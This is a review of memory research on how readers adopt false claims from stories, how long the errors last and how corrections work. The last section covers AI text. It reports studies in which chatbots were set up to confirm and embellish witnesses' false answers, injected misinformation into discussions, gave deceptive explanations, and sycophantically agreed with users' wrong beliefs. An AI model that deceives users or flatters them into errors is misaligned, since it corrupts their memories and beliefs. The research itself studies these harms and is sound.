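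The new experiments followed the usual procedure, with falsehoods like "The fastest land animal is the leopard", truth ratings from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), and a multiple-choice knowledge check at the end. In the first experiment, 40 undergraduates and 45 adults aged 66 to 82 did everything in one session. In the second, 42 undergraduates and 36 adults aged 70 to 83 read the repeated statements twice and came back one to three days later. Brashier reports the average truth ratings for false statements.

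| Experiment | Group | Known, new | Known, repeated | Unknown, new | Unknown, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Young | 3.06 | 3.31 | 3.94 | 4.17 |
| 1 | Older | 2.62 | 2.72 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| 2 | Young | 2.77 | 3.12 | 3.89 | 4.15 |
| 2 | Older | 2.14 | 2.28 | 3.57 | 3.85 |

Repetition made falsehoods seem truer to both undergraduates and older adults when they didn't know the correct fact. When they did know it, repetition raised undergraduates' truth ratings by 0.25 and 0.35 points in the two experiments, and older adults' ratings by only 0.10 and 0.14, neither of which was statistically reliable. The older adults knew more of the facts (63% and 52%, compared with 40% and 37% for the undergraduates), but that can't explain the difference because the analysis sorts facts by what each person knew.

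The evidence that knowledge protects older adults but not younger ones is weaker than those averages suggest. Knowledge would have to reduce the effect of repetition more in older adults, and this age difference was barely reliable in the second experiment and not reliable in the first. Repetition also slightly raised older adults' ratings of known falsehoods in both experiments. In a smaller experiment, 21 older adults answered only "true" or "false", and repetition raised their belief in unknown falsehoods from 48% to 60% and in known ones from 26% to 30%. The three small rises for known falsehoods suggest that knowledge reduces the effect in older adults without eliminating it.

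Lucky guesses may have exaggerated the age difference, too. The knowledge check offered the right answer, the false one and "don't know". In the first experiment, the undergraduates chose the right answer 40% of the time and the false one 22% of the time. If all their wrong answers were guesses, and a guess was as likely to be right as wrong, more than half of their "known" facts would have been lucky guesses. For the older adults, the share would have been about a quarter. In the second experiment, the undergraduates chose the false answer only 8% of the time, so guesses could make up at most about a fifth of their known facts, too few to explain a rise of 0.35 points. The second experiment is the better evidence on both counts.

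Before any repetition, older adults rated known falsehoods as less true than young adults did. Repetition adds less to the believability of implausible claims, so firmer knowledge alone might explain its smaller effect on older adults. Brashier leaves open whether older adults retrieve their knowledge more easily or rely on it as a strategy, perhaps to make up for a weaker memory of recent events.

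Young adults can use their knowledge similarly when a task directs them to. In another of Brashier's experiments, 99 undergraduates first rated statements for either interest or truth. Among those who had rated interest, repetition raised the share of well-known falsehoods judged true from 46% to 56%. Among those who had rated truth, the share was 46% for new falsehoods and 43% for repeated ones. The undergraduates already knew the relevant facts, so part of the age difference may lie in whether people use their knowledge without being asked.

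### When leaning on knowledge is no help

Older adults lose their advantage when they have to remember something about the text instead of a fact about the world. Brashier describes a 2005 study by Skurnik and colleagues in which people read claims labeled true or false, such as "Corn chips contain twice as much fat as potato chips." After a delay, young adults were better at rejecting a claim if they had seen it marked "false" three times instead of once, but older adults were more likely to call it true. Repetition had made the claim familiar to the older adults, and they had forgotten the label. They also couldn't use general knowledge to reject the claim, because few people know how much fat is in corn chips.

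Relying on prior knowledge is also a disadvantage when an error fits it. *A Double-Edged Sword*, a study of how prior knowledge affects memory in ageing, argues that older people lean towards information that agrees with what they know, and may find it harder to suppress such information when it is misleading. Naming St. Petersburg instead of Moscow as Russia's capital, for example, fits much of what a well-read person knows about the country. The experiments on stories could directly test whether older adults resist plausible errors less well than implausible ones.

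### Why older children learn more errors

Fazio and Marsh (2008), in *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, found that stories misled older children more than younger ones, even though older children know more about the world. Children in the early school years listened to stories containing correct and incorrect facts. Children of all ages answered more questions correctly after hearing the right fact, but only the older children gave the stories' errors as answers.

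The older children were better than the younger ones at remembering where they had heard the errors. Fazio and Marsh's explanation resembles the one for people with dementia. In their account, children of all ages could produce correct facts from what they already knew, but repeating errors required new memories, which the older children were better at forming.

A child's growing knowledge should help protect her from errors, but her memory can improve faster than her knowledge. In an invented example using the ratio model, the strength of the correct fact rises from 4 to 6 between two ages, while the strength of a newly heard error rises from 0.8 to 3. The chance that the error comes to mind first doubles from 17% to 33%, even though the older child knows the fact better.

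Research on memory for events has found a similar pattern under some conditions. *The malleability of developmental trends in neutral and negative memory illusions* reports an experiment in which children of about 6 and 7, children of about 11 and 12, and adults watched a video and then received misinformation about details that fit the scene but weren't in it. The older children and the adults accepted more of it than the younger children did. Most earlier studies had found that susceptibility falls with age, and the paper links the reversal to situations that focus on the meaning of an event. A child who doesn't see how the details of a scene are related has less reason to accept a false detail because it fits.

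Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020) describes research by Fazio and her team with 5-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults. All three groups were more likely to judge repeated statements true, to a similar extent, and knowing better did not protect them. A child can judge a statement true just because it feels familiar, but to give a story's error as an answer, she has to produce the name herself. This may be why repetition affects 5-year-olds about as much as adults, while the youngest children in the story experiment did not reliably repeat any of its errors.

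### What a low error count can hide

Experts, healthy older adults, people with early Alzheimer's disease and young children all repeat fewer errors from stories than their comparison groups do, but for different reasons.

| Group | Compared with | General knowledge | Memory for the text | Story errors given later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, in their own field | People outside the field | Richer | No known difference | Fewer |
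| Healthy older adults | Young adults | Richer | Similar learning from stories | Fewer |
| People with early Alzheimer's disease | Healthy adults | Not richer | Weaker | Fewer |
| Younger children | Older children | Poorer | Weaker | Fewer |

To adopt an error, a reader has to remember it and fail to use what she knows. Experts and healthy older adults seem to adopt fewer errors mostly because they use their knowledge, while people with dementia and young children often don't remember the error. The most susceptible readers have good memories but don't habitually check what they read, which describes the university students in most of these experiments fairly well. Their suggestibility may be close to the highest of any group, so it is a poor guide to how a retired teacher or a seven-year-old would respond to the same story.

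A reader who resists a story's errors because she remembers the text poorly is also likely to forget true facts that are entirely new to her. She may still benefit when the story reminds her of something she half knows, as the people with dementia did.

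## How long adopted errors last and how they are corrected

The people with dementia adopted few errors because they soon forgot much of what they had read. Within a few weeks, even a student with an excellent memory will forget most of a story. If she has known for years that Moscow is the capital of Russia, she may go back to answering "Moscow" as she forgets the story. But she may still remember the name "St. Petersburg" and forget only that she read it in a story.

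### What is left after days or weeks

Barber and colleagues found that over two days, answers taken from the stories shifted from "Remember" to "Just Know", the label for answers that come without any memory of learning them. This happened with errors as well as correct facts, so an error that a reader could at first trace to a story may feel like general knowledge two days later.

The shift was larger for correct facts. Many readers probably knew those facts already and could still recall them after forgetting the story. An error they first read in the story has less to support it once they forget the story.

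Readers lose track of sources over the same period. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, cite 2003 experiments by Marsh and colleagues in which readers could usually tell what had come from the stories soon after reading them, but were less accurate a week later.

The 2003 experiments suggested that taking a test in the meantime helps answers last. Barber and colleagues found that repeated testing also weakened the shift towards "Just Know". So a reader who writes "St. Petersburg" on a first test is probably more likely to write it again, though she may also remember better where the name came from.

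In the invented example of the ratio model of recall, the chance that "St. Petersburg" came to mind first fell from 30% to 15% as memory of the story faded. If writing the error on a first test stops it from fading, the chance stays at 30%. Studies that test the same people twice can therefore make errors seem to last longer than they do in ordinary life, where readers are not usually tested after finishing a novel.

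A drop in story errors doesn't prove that knowledge has come back, because readers who have forgotten the story's wrong answer, "St. Petersburg", may leave the question blank. Correct answers must also increase, for instance from 50 to 65 in 100 over a week, while readers of the neutral version stay at 70.

Appel and Richter avoided the problem of repeated testing by questioning different people at each delay. They translated and adapted "The Kidnapping", the story that Rapp and colleagues later had students correct. Of their 81 participants, 58 read a version with eight true and eight false claims, and the rest read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated their agreement with statements about the claims right after reading, and the other half two weeks later.

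People who had read a false claim agreed less with the truth than people who read the unrelated story did. The difference was 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately after reading and 0.61 points two weeks later. Reading true claims made no reliable difference at either time. People who said they enjoy thinking hard were no less affected by the false claims than anyone else.

Persuasion researchers call such a delayed increase a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget the reason to discount a message sooner than they forget the message itself. Here the reason would be that the claims came from fiction. Appel and Richter acknowledge that they didn't test this explanation, and suggest that reminding people of the source when they give their ratings might remove the effect.

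The evidence that beliefs kept changing is also weaker than the two averages suggest. The gap between true and false claims widened reliably, from 0.34 to 0.76 points, but part of that came from a small rise after true claims. The change for false claims alone, 0.27 points, is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. The experiment does show that the effect of the false claims was still present after two weeks.

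That result need not conflict with the idea that story errors fade. A reader has to recall a particular name to write "St. Petersburg" on a test, but she needs only a vague sense that there are arguments against the claim that exercise strengthens the heart to agree with it a little less. She can keep that sense long after she has forgotten who made the arguments.

### Noticing the error and replacing it

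A reader may act on a false belief before it fades, so it is better to correct her than to wait. Mullet and Marsh (2015) argue in *Correcting false memories* that a correction works only if the person notices her mistake and learns the right answer.

They studied mistakes that people make without reading anything false. After reading that a karate champion hit a cinder block, people often remember that he broke it. In the first experiment, 78 undergraduates read 42 sentences, 30 of which were likely to cause this kind of mistake, and then filled in missing words from memory. As feedback, they saw each original sentence for four seconds. Some saw it right after answering, while others saw all the sentences together five minutes after finishing the test. Everyone then took the same test again.

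| Feedback | Typical mistake, first test | Typical mistake, second test | Correct, first test | Correct, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 34% | 4% | 24% | 79% |
| Delayed | 33% | 9% | 19% | 68% |

Both kinds of feedback removed most of the mistakes, but immediate feedback removed more. This is unusual, because people often learn more from delayed feedback, which gives them a second, spaced chance to study. Mullet and Marsh think someone who reads "hit" moments after writing "broke" can see the difference, whereas five minutes later she may read the correct sentence without realising that it contradicts her answer. A second experiment tested this by asking some participants, as they saw each sentence, whether their earlier answer had been correct. Conditions that made people compare the two versions nearly eliminated the mistakes.

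Noticing an error was not enough to correct it, however. When people were told they were wrong but not given the correct answer, the rate of false memories stayed roughly the same. Mullet and Marsh cite an earlier word-list experiment in which people marked their own errors with an X while listening to the correct list, yet later recalled between 30% and 50% of those errors again.

These results help explain why feedback reduced the errors that students took from history films when looking for inaccuracies had not.

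Being told "wrong" might help people more when they are neglecting their knowledge, because they already have the right answer in memory. If a teacher rejects "St. Petersburg" as the capital of Russia, a student who knows the capital can think again and find "Moscow", but one who never learned it can only guess. Participants in the karate experiments had no stored fact to fall back on except the sentence itself. An experiment could test this idea by comparing the two kinds of feedback on both facts that people had earlier shown they knew and facts they had not.

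### Why confident errors are easy to correct but can return

Hypercorrection is the tendency to correct confident errors more readily than guesses. It occurs with general knowledge, and Fazio and Marsh (2010), in *Correcting False Memories*, found it for misremembered sentences too.

Surprise seems to be the reason people correct confident errors more readily. A person certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia pays attention when she reads that it is Canberra. Fazio's dissertation, *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010), reports that people remembered the source of feedback better when it clashed with what they expected, either because they had been confident and wrong or because they had been unsure and right.

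In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) asked people science questions, had them rate their confidence in their answers, and then gave them the correct answers. Half of the participants answered the questions again immediately, and the other half did so a week later. After a week, people were still more likely to have corrected their confident errors than their less confident ones, but they had forgotten some of the corrections. When they forgot a correction, they were more likely to repeat the original error if they had been confident of it.

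These invented figures, for 100 errors of each kind, show how both findings can be true:

| Original error | Right when retested at once | Right after a week | Same error after a week | Another wrong answer or blank after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Unsure | 80 | 55 | 10 | 35 |

Here people correct more of their confident errors than of their guesses at both times. They also repeat more of their confident errors, because someone who forgets that the capital of Australia is Canberra still remembers Sydney and gives that answer again. Someone who only guessed Sydney has often forgotten the guess too, so she makes a new one or leaves a blank.

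Memory Key, a website about memory research, attributes the return of errors to recency and frequency. People recall the correction at first because it is recent, but they have used the old answer for years. As the correction becomes less recent, only repetition can make it strong enough to be recalled instead of the old answer. In Duke Today (2012), Butler also recommends repetition, with students retrieving the correct answer several times so that they don't return to the error.

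Fazio's dissertation reports a more encouraging result. Confident errors that people corrected after feedback were still corrected a week later. The two findings are compatible if her participants had already given the right answer once after the feedback, since retrieving it would have strengthened their memory of it. The findings would also cover different sets of errors, and an error that people have demonstrably corrected is more likely to stay corrected than one for which they have only seen the answer.

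Readers who adopt an error from a story in knowledge neglect research should be less likely to relapse after correction than people with a long-held misconception, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A reader who picks up "St. Petersburg" as the capital of Russia already knew it was Moscow, so the correct answer is the older and more practiced one. When her memory of both the story and the correction has faded, she should tend to return to that answer, provided she hasn't spent the intervening weeks repeating "St. Petersburg".

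### Corrections that repeat the false claim

Many corrections state the error before denying it. A teacher might write: "Many people think that St. Petersburg is the capital of Russia. It isn't. It was the capital under the tsars, but the Bolsheviks moved the government to Moscow in 1918." Psychologists call this a refutation. Repeating a falsehood can make it seem truer, so stating the error first looks risky.

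Frick and colleagues describe the knowledge revision components framework, a theory of why refutations work. It assumes that people can't completely erase stored information, so a correction has to change what comes to mind along with it. Mentioning St. Petersburg reminds the reader of the old claim while she is reading the new one, so she can connect the two in memory. Later, a question that brings St. Petersburg to mind can also remind her that it is no longer the capital.

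The two claims then compete, and the explanation gives the true one an advantage by linking "Moscow" to 1918, the Bolsheviks and the end of the empire, all of which can help bring it to mind. The explanation also accounts for the detail that made St. Petersburg plausible. This may be why a causal explanation removed the reading delay in the experiments by Kendeou and colleagues.

Adding an explanation to a correction doesn't always improve the answers people give later. Lithander, Geraci and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students’ and Teachers’ Later Reasoning*, had students judge 40 statements about learning and the brain, half of them popular myths. Some then read each statement with a label such as "this statement is false", some read the label and an explanation, and others only reread the statements. A week later, the 110 students in the first experiment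 were much better at rejecting the myths if they had received either kind of feedback, while those who had only reread the statements got worse. The explanation added no measurable benefit, though with 34 students in one group and 43 in the other, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

This result need not contradict Mullet and Marsh, even though a plain "false" worked. The students only had to say whether a statement was true or false, so "false" told them all they needed. Someone who has to name the capital of Russia needs more, because learning that "St. Petersburg" is false doesn't tell them which other city is correct.

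Lithander and colleagues also tested whether people applied the corrections. One scenario described Juan, who considers himself a "kinesthetic learner" and so moves around and chews gum while reading his textbook. Students who had learned that matching lessons to learning styles doesn't help were more likely to reject his reasoning a week later. Teachers also stopped endorsing the myths when asked about them directly, but feedback did not improve their judgement of the scenarios. The teachers may have used the ideas at work for so long that a case like Juan's brought the old belief to mind before the correction.

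### When there was never a correct fact to recall

When a false claim concerns a new event, readers have no prior knowledge of the event to check it against. In a standard experiment, people read that gas cylinders and oil paints caused a warehouse fire, and later that there were none in the building. Many still refer to them when they explain the fire. Mullet and Marsh note that a more strongly worded denial can increase this reliance, and that the best remedy is to offer another cause, such as evidence of arson.

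These readers are not neglecting knowledge, because none of them knew what caused the fire before reading about it. The denial removes the only explanation they have, and if the correction fades, they have no earlier knowledge of the cause to return to. A study of invented or recent news can therefore show how well a correction lasts, but not whether people return to what they already knew.

Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023), in *Combatting rumors around the French election*, measured how long the effect of fact-checking lasts, using real articles from the 2017 presidential campaign, including one about the rumour that Emmanuel Macron had worn an earpiece during a debate. Participants in the first two experiments were Americans, most of whom had followed the election little or not at all. In the second experiment, 276 people rated a false rumour on a scale from 0 (very inaccurate) to 10 (very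 accurate). The average rating was 4.41 before they read the fact-checking article, 1.78 just after and 2.60 a week later, so about a third of the drop had reversed.

Readers forgot most of the evidence. Those who summarised the article straight away gave 19% of its points, and a comparable group who summarised it a week later gave 9%. Answering questions about the article on the first day helped people remember its details later, but their belief in the rumour stayed no lower than that of people who weren't asked questions. This counts against the idea that practice in recalling a correction stops errors from returning. However, everyone had rated the rumour once after reading the article, so even the group without the questions had practised the main conclusion.

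The articles worked less well in France, where readers had more relevant knowledge and political loyalties. Among the Americans, too, those who had followed the election more closely believed the false rumours more a week after the correction, even after accounting for their initial beliefs. This kind of prior knowledge differs from knowing a fact that refutes the claim. A person who follows a campaign closely may have heard the rumour several times or may want it to be true.

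Researchers who invent false news have a duty to undo the harm, and their debriefings are a good test of how well a thorough correction works. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up 1,547 readers of an Irish news site who had seen two of four invented stories about COVID-19. One story claimed that people who drank more than three cups of coffee a day were less likely to have severe symptoms. Immediately after the first session, the researchers showed each person the false stories again, explained that the stories were made up, and gave true information on the subject.

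A week later, average belief in the invented stories had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants found the stories they had seen debunked slightly less believable (18.9) than invented ones they were seeing for the first time (22.1). Repetition normally makes stories more believable, so the debriefing seems to have more than cancelled that effect.

Some participants remembered stories that they didn't believe, though. Participants were more likely to say that they remembered a story from outside the study if it had been debunked earlier than if it was new. For the story about coffee, the figures were 9.8% and 4.5%. At the end of the follow-up, the researchers again told participants that all four stories were false and asked what they now remembered and believed. For each story, between 18% and 25% said that they remembered it but didn't believe it had happened. The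 most persistent story was that the designers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, the political data firm. Even after the second debriefing, 11.5% said that they remembered the events and believed they had happened.

For ethical reasons, Greene and Murphy debriefed every participant, so some of the decline may be due to the passing of a week. Fewer than half of the original 4,228 participants came back, and they may have taken the debriefing more seriously than the rest.

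Researchers should also tell participants in story experiments which of the stories' claims were false and what the correct answers are, because saying only that the stories contained errors amounts to another general warning. According to Greene and Murphy, fewer than a quarter of misinformation papers in a recent six-year period reported a debriefing that addressed the specific false claims.

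## Whether people adopt false claims from AI text and chatbots

Experimenters who plant errors in a story can later tell readers which claims were false. People who use a chatbot such as ChatGPT get no such debriefing. The language model behind it, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, sometimes produces false statements that are as fluent as true ones, and often nobody has checked them.

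The main experiments on AI text so far show that people adopt false claims from it, but they did not include a check of whether participants already knew enough to reject those claims, so ignorance could explain much of the effect. Only one series of experiments gives good reason to think that people gave up correct answers of their own.

### Chatbots that mislead witnesses and readers

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) adapted the classic eyewitness experiment. They showed 200 people a silent security-camera film of an armed robbery at a shop. A control group went straight to a memory test. The other three groups first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was whether there was a security camera where the robbers dropped off the car, although they had arrived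 on foot.

One group answered these questions on an online form and another in a chat window that presented them in turn. The last group talked to a language-model chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with every answer and build on it. If a participant said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot replied that this was correct and that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle. Everyone took the memory test that day and again a week later. The table gives the share of the five false details that participants accepted.

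| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Chan and colleagues emphasise that the false memories from the language-model chatbot had not faded after a week. But errors in the control group almost doubled in that time, so the difference between the chatbot and control groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16.

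The scripted chatbot was not reliably more harmful than the form, which suggests the chat window itself matters little. The extra harm came from replies that confirmed a wrong answer and embellished it. A human interviewer who did the same might mislead witnesses just as much, but the experiment did not test this.

Participants knew about the robbery only from the film, and the researchers didn't check what each person had noticed. A participant who never saw how the robbers arrived had no correct memory to neglect.

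In a second experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article and then did nothing more, read an AI-written summary of it, or discussed it with a chatbot. For some participants, the summary or chatbot introduced false points. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) adds that the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, that each of the five groups had 36 people, and that the test followed without a long delay. Participants had to say whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

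People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

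Neither account mentions a test of what participants already knew about the subjects. The questions were also about what the article said rather than what was true, so a participant could remember a false point from the chat, misremember it as part of the article, and still not believe it.

### Wrong answers to questions people could have got right

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran the experiments that come closest to knowledge neglect, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had no help, while others could see answers from a language model that was almost always wrong about these details.

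In the second to fourth studies, the researchers also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Participants in the fourth study saw the AI's answer automatically, while those in the other studies had to ask for it.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
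| 2, AI on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, AI on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, AI on request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, AI shown unasked | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, AI shown unasked | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Correct answers among unpaid participants fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. If the AI had misled only people who had no idea of the answer, wrong answers would have replaced "I don't know" and the number of correct answers would not have changed. Because Marcoccia and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, they can infer that some participants abandoned answers they "knew, or could have reached".

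The payments support this inference. Among people who saw the AI's answers, payments of 10 cents raised correct answers by 5 to 7 points. Money can't teach people facts they don't know, so some unpaid participants probably could have answered correctly but didn't.

The fall in correct answers still isn't a measure of knowledge neglect, because the experiments didn't check how many of those answers each participant firmly knew. Some of the correct answers without AI must have been lucky guesses, since football shirts come in a limited range of colours, and some participants may have looked answers up. The experiments also had no delay, so they show people accepting bad advice immediately but don't show whether people repeat it from memory later.

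It was reasonable for participants to take the advice, since they couldn't know that the researchers had picked questions this model would get wrong. Several newer models often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. The experiment tested how people respond when a chatbot is wrong, so its results can't be used to estimate how often chatbots are wrong.

When questions are hard, people have less knowledge to neglect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on the explanations and sources that accompany AI answers. Participants shown only the answers agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, and the wrong answers evidently sounded more plausible. Much of the agreement with wrong answers therefore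 probably reflects ignorance rather than knowledge neglect.

Reasoning puzzles need no special knowledge, so a person can reject a wrong answer by working out the right one. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, people solved about 46% of the puzzles alone, 71% with correct advice from a chatbot, and about 31% with wrong advice. Wrong advice also made them more confident. Shaw and Nave found that neither time pressure nor incentives removed the harm. Participants therefore set aside reasoning they were capable of, which resembles knowledge neglect, but the experiments did not test facts they had learned earlier.

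### False explanations and search summaries

A language model can give reasons for any claim, true or false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested how much such reasons affect what people believe. Each of 1,192 participants rated 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI verdict, and could then change the rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

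Wrong verdicts raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. The comparison seems to be with correct verdicts, so each gap may partly reflect the benefit of honest verdicts rather than the harm of deceptive ones.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest this may be because falsehoods are more novel and emotional. A simpler possibility is that many participants' initial ratings were already roughly correct, so honest explanations had less to correct.

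Danry and colleagues measured prior knowledge only by asking participants how much they knew about each topic. People who claimed to know more were no better at resisting deceptive verdicts, and they believed false headlines slightly more when the headlines came with a deceptive explanation. But someone can feel well informed about politics without knowing whether a particular event took place. The researchers call for an objective test of knowledge.

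One of their trivia examples shows why such a test matters. Their table of materials lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so if the researchers scored the item that way, participants who knew this and stuck to it were marked wrong.

AI summaries now appear above ordinary search results, so people read them without asking a chatbot anything. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health issues. Summaries that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes towards their own position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with a page without a summary. Summaries stressing harms had a larger effect at the top of the page than in the middle.

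Summaries stressing benefits had less effect on the attitudes of people who said they were familiar with the issue, but familiarity made no reliable difference to the effect of summaries stressing harms. The issues were matters of debate, so participants had no single correct answer to neglect, and their familiarity was again self-reported. The experiment shows that an unrequested summary can persuade people, but it doesn't show that a false summary displaces a fact they know.

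### How a chatbot differs from a printed story

People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so a direct answer, such as the name of Russia's capital to someone who asked for it, probably causes less knowledge neglect than the details around an answer. Someone who knows that the capital is Moscow may ask for a short history of the Russian navy and pass over a clause that calls St. Petersburg the current capital, as she would in a novel.

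When a reader does accept a false answer from a chatbot, the answer may be easier to recall later because the chatbot's reply often repeats the words of the question. If the question comes up again, those words can bring the answer back to mind.

People seem to accept an AI's answers even when they haven't asked for them. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answers automatically did no better than people in the earlier studies who had to request them.

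A chatbot's confident prose may also discourage people from looking for their own answer. Unpaid participants in the second of the film studies rated their confidence at an average of 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it, although far fewer of their answers were correct with AI. They may have been more confident partly because an answer on the screen takes no effort to retrieve.

A chatbot user who doubts an answer can ask again, which a reader of a novel can't do. This helps if the second reply contains new evidence, but the same model may repeat its mistake or agree with the user even when the user is wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests by Wang and colleagues in which a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.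 So if a person picks up a wrong answer such as "St. Petersburg" from a story and mentions it when she asks a chatbot, the chatbot may confirm her error.

Batista and Griffiths show that agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose she has seen the sequence 2-4-6 and wants to know the rule behind it. She thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. For illustration, say the narrow rule allows 10 sequences and the broad one 40, including those 10. She proposes the narrow rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as an example.

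If she assumes the example was drawn at random from the true rule, it is four times as likely under the narrow rule (1 in 10) as under the broad one (1 in 40). Her belief in the narrow rule should then rise from 50% to 80%, and a second example of the same kind should raise it to 94%. But the chatbot chose the examples to fit her guess, so they are no evidence about which rule is true. If the broad rule is true, three-quarters of randomly chosen examples would have refuted her guess.

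More generally, let $d_0$ be what users have seen at the start, $d_1$ the chatbot's example, and $h$ any possible rule. If users choose their guesses in proportion to their beliefs, and the chatbot draws its examples from whatever rule each user guesses, then averaged over users and examples

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

As a group, users end up believing each rule exactly as much as before. Individually, they become surer of whatever they first guessed.

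Batista and Griffiths tested this by giving 557 people three rounds with a chatbot to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, which was that all three must be even. Among those who gave a final answer, 29.5% found the rule if the chatbot showed random even sequences, but only 5.9% did if it behaved normally. When the researchers instructed it to confirm people's guesses, the rate was 8.4%. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as the deliberately agreeable ones.

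This result suggests that asking a chatbot about a false belief can strengthen the belief even when the chatbot introduces no new falsehood. It isn't an example of knowledge neglect, because nobody could have known the rule beforehand.

Long conversations may make this worse. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of whom had developed delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The user's influence on the chatbot was stronger at first but faded faster than the chatbot's influence on the user. The participants were unusual, as they were recruited largely through a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots. The analysis also shows only which kinds of messages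 tended to follow others, not what caused them. Moreover, delusions such as believing one has made a chatbot conscious are very different from simple factual errors such as getting a capital city wrong.

### Remembering what came from AI

Someone who distrusts chatbots can discount a claim only if she remembers that it came from one. People who write with a chatbot may find this hard, because its words and theirs end up in the same text. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each idea. Participants did each step sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they saw these sentences mixed with unfamiliar ones and had to say who had come up with each idea and who had written each sentence.

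Participants were best at identifying the source of an idea when they had both come up with it and written the sentence themselves. If the idea came from the chatbot and they wrote the sentence, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95% lower. If the idea was theirs and the chatbot wrote the sentence, the odds were 86% lower. Using the chatbot for both steps caused less confusion than using it for only one, but more than working alone.

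When the odds of a correct answer fall by 95%, the share of correct answers falls by less. If, hypothetically, people were right about 90% of the ideas they had developed alone, the odds would be 9 to 1. Cutting those odds by 95% leaves 0.45 to 1, or 31% correct, and cutting them by 86% leaves about 56% correct. Participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

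A student who rewrites a chatbot's explanation in her notes produces the combination people remembered worst in the experiment, an AI's idea in their own words. If the explanation contains an error, she may later mistake the error for something she worked out or already knew. But the experiment didn't use false claims or test general knowledge.

### Warnings and expressed doubt

General warnings did not protect readers of stories, and it is hard to find direct tests of whether a chatbot's permanent disclaimer reduces what people later repeat from its answers. Researchers have paid more attention to doubt expressed in the answer itself. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt, some in the first person and others impersonal, to wrong answers from an AI search engine for medical questions. They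 measured how much participants relied on the system and how accurate their answers were, but not what they remembered later.

Expressed doubt can help as a specific warning does, but only if it accompanies a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and it adds "I'm not sure" to 6 of those and to 9 of the right ones. A user who checks those 15 answers will find 6 errors. If the phrase were added to 15 answers at random, she would find only one or two on average. But the other 4 errors in the first case come without any sign of doubt, and she may trust them more because of that.

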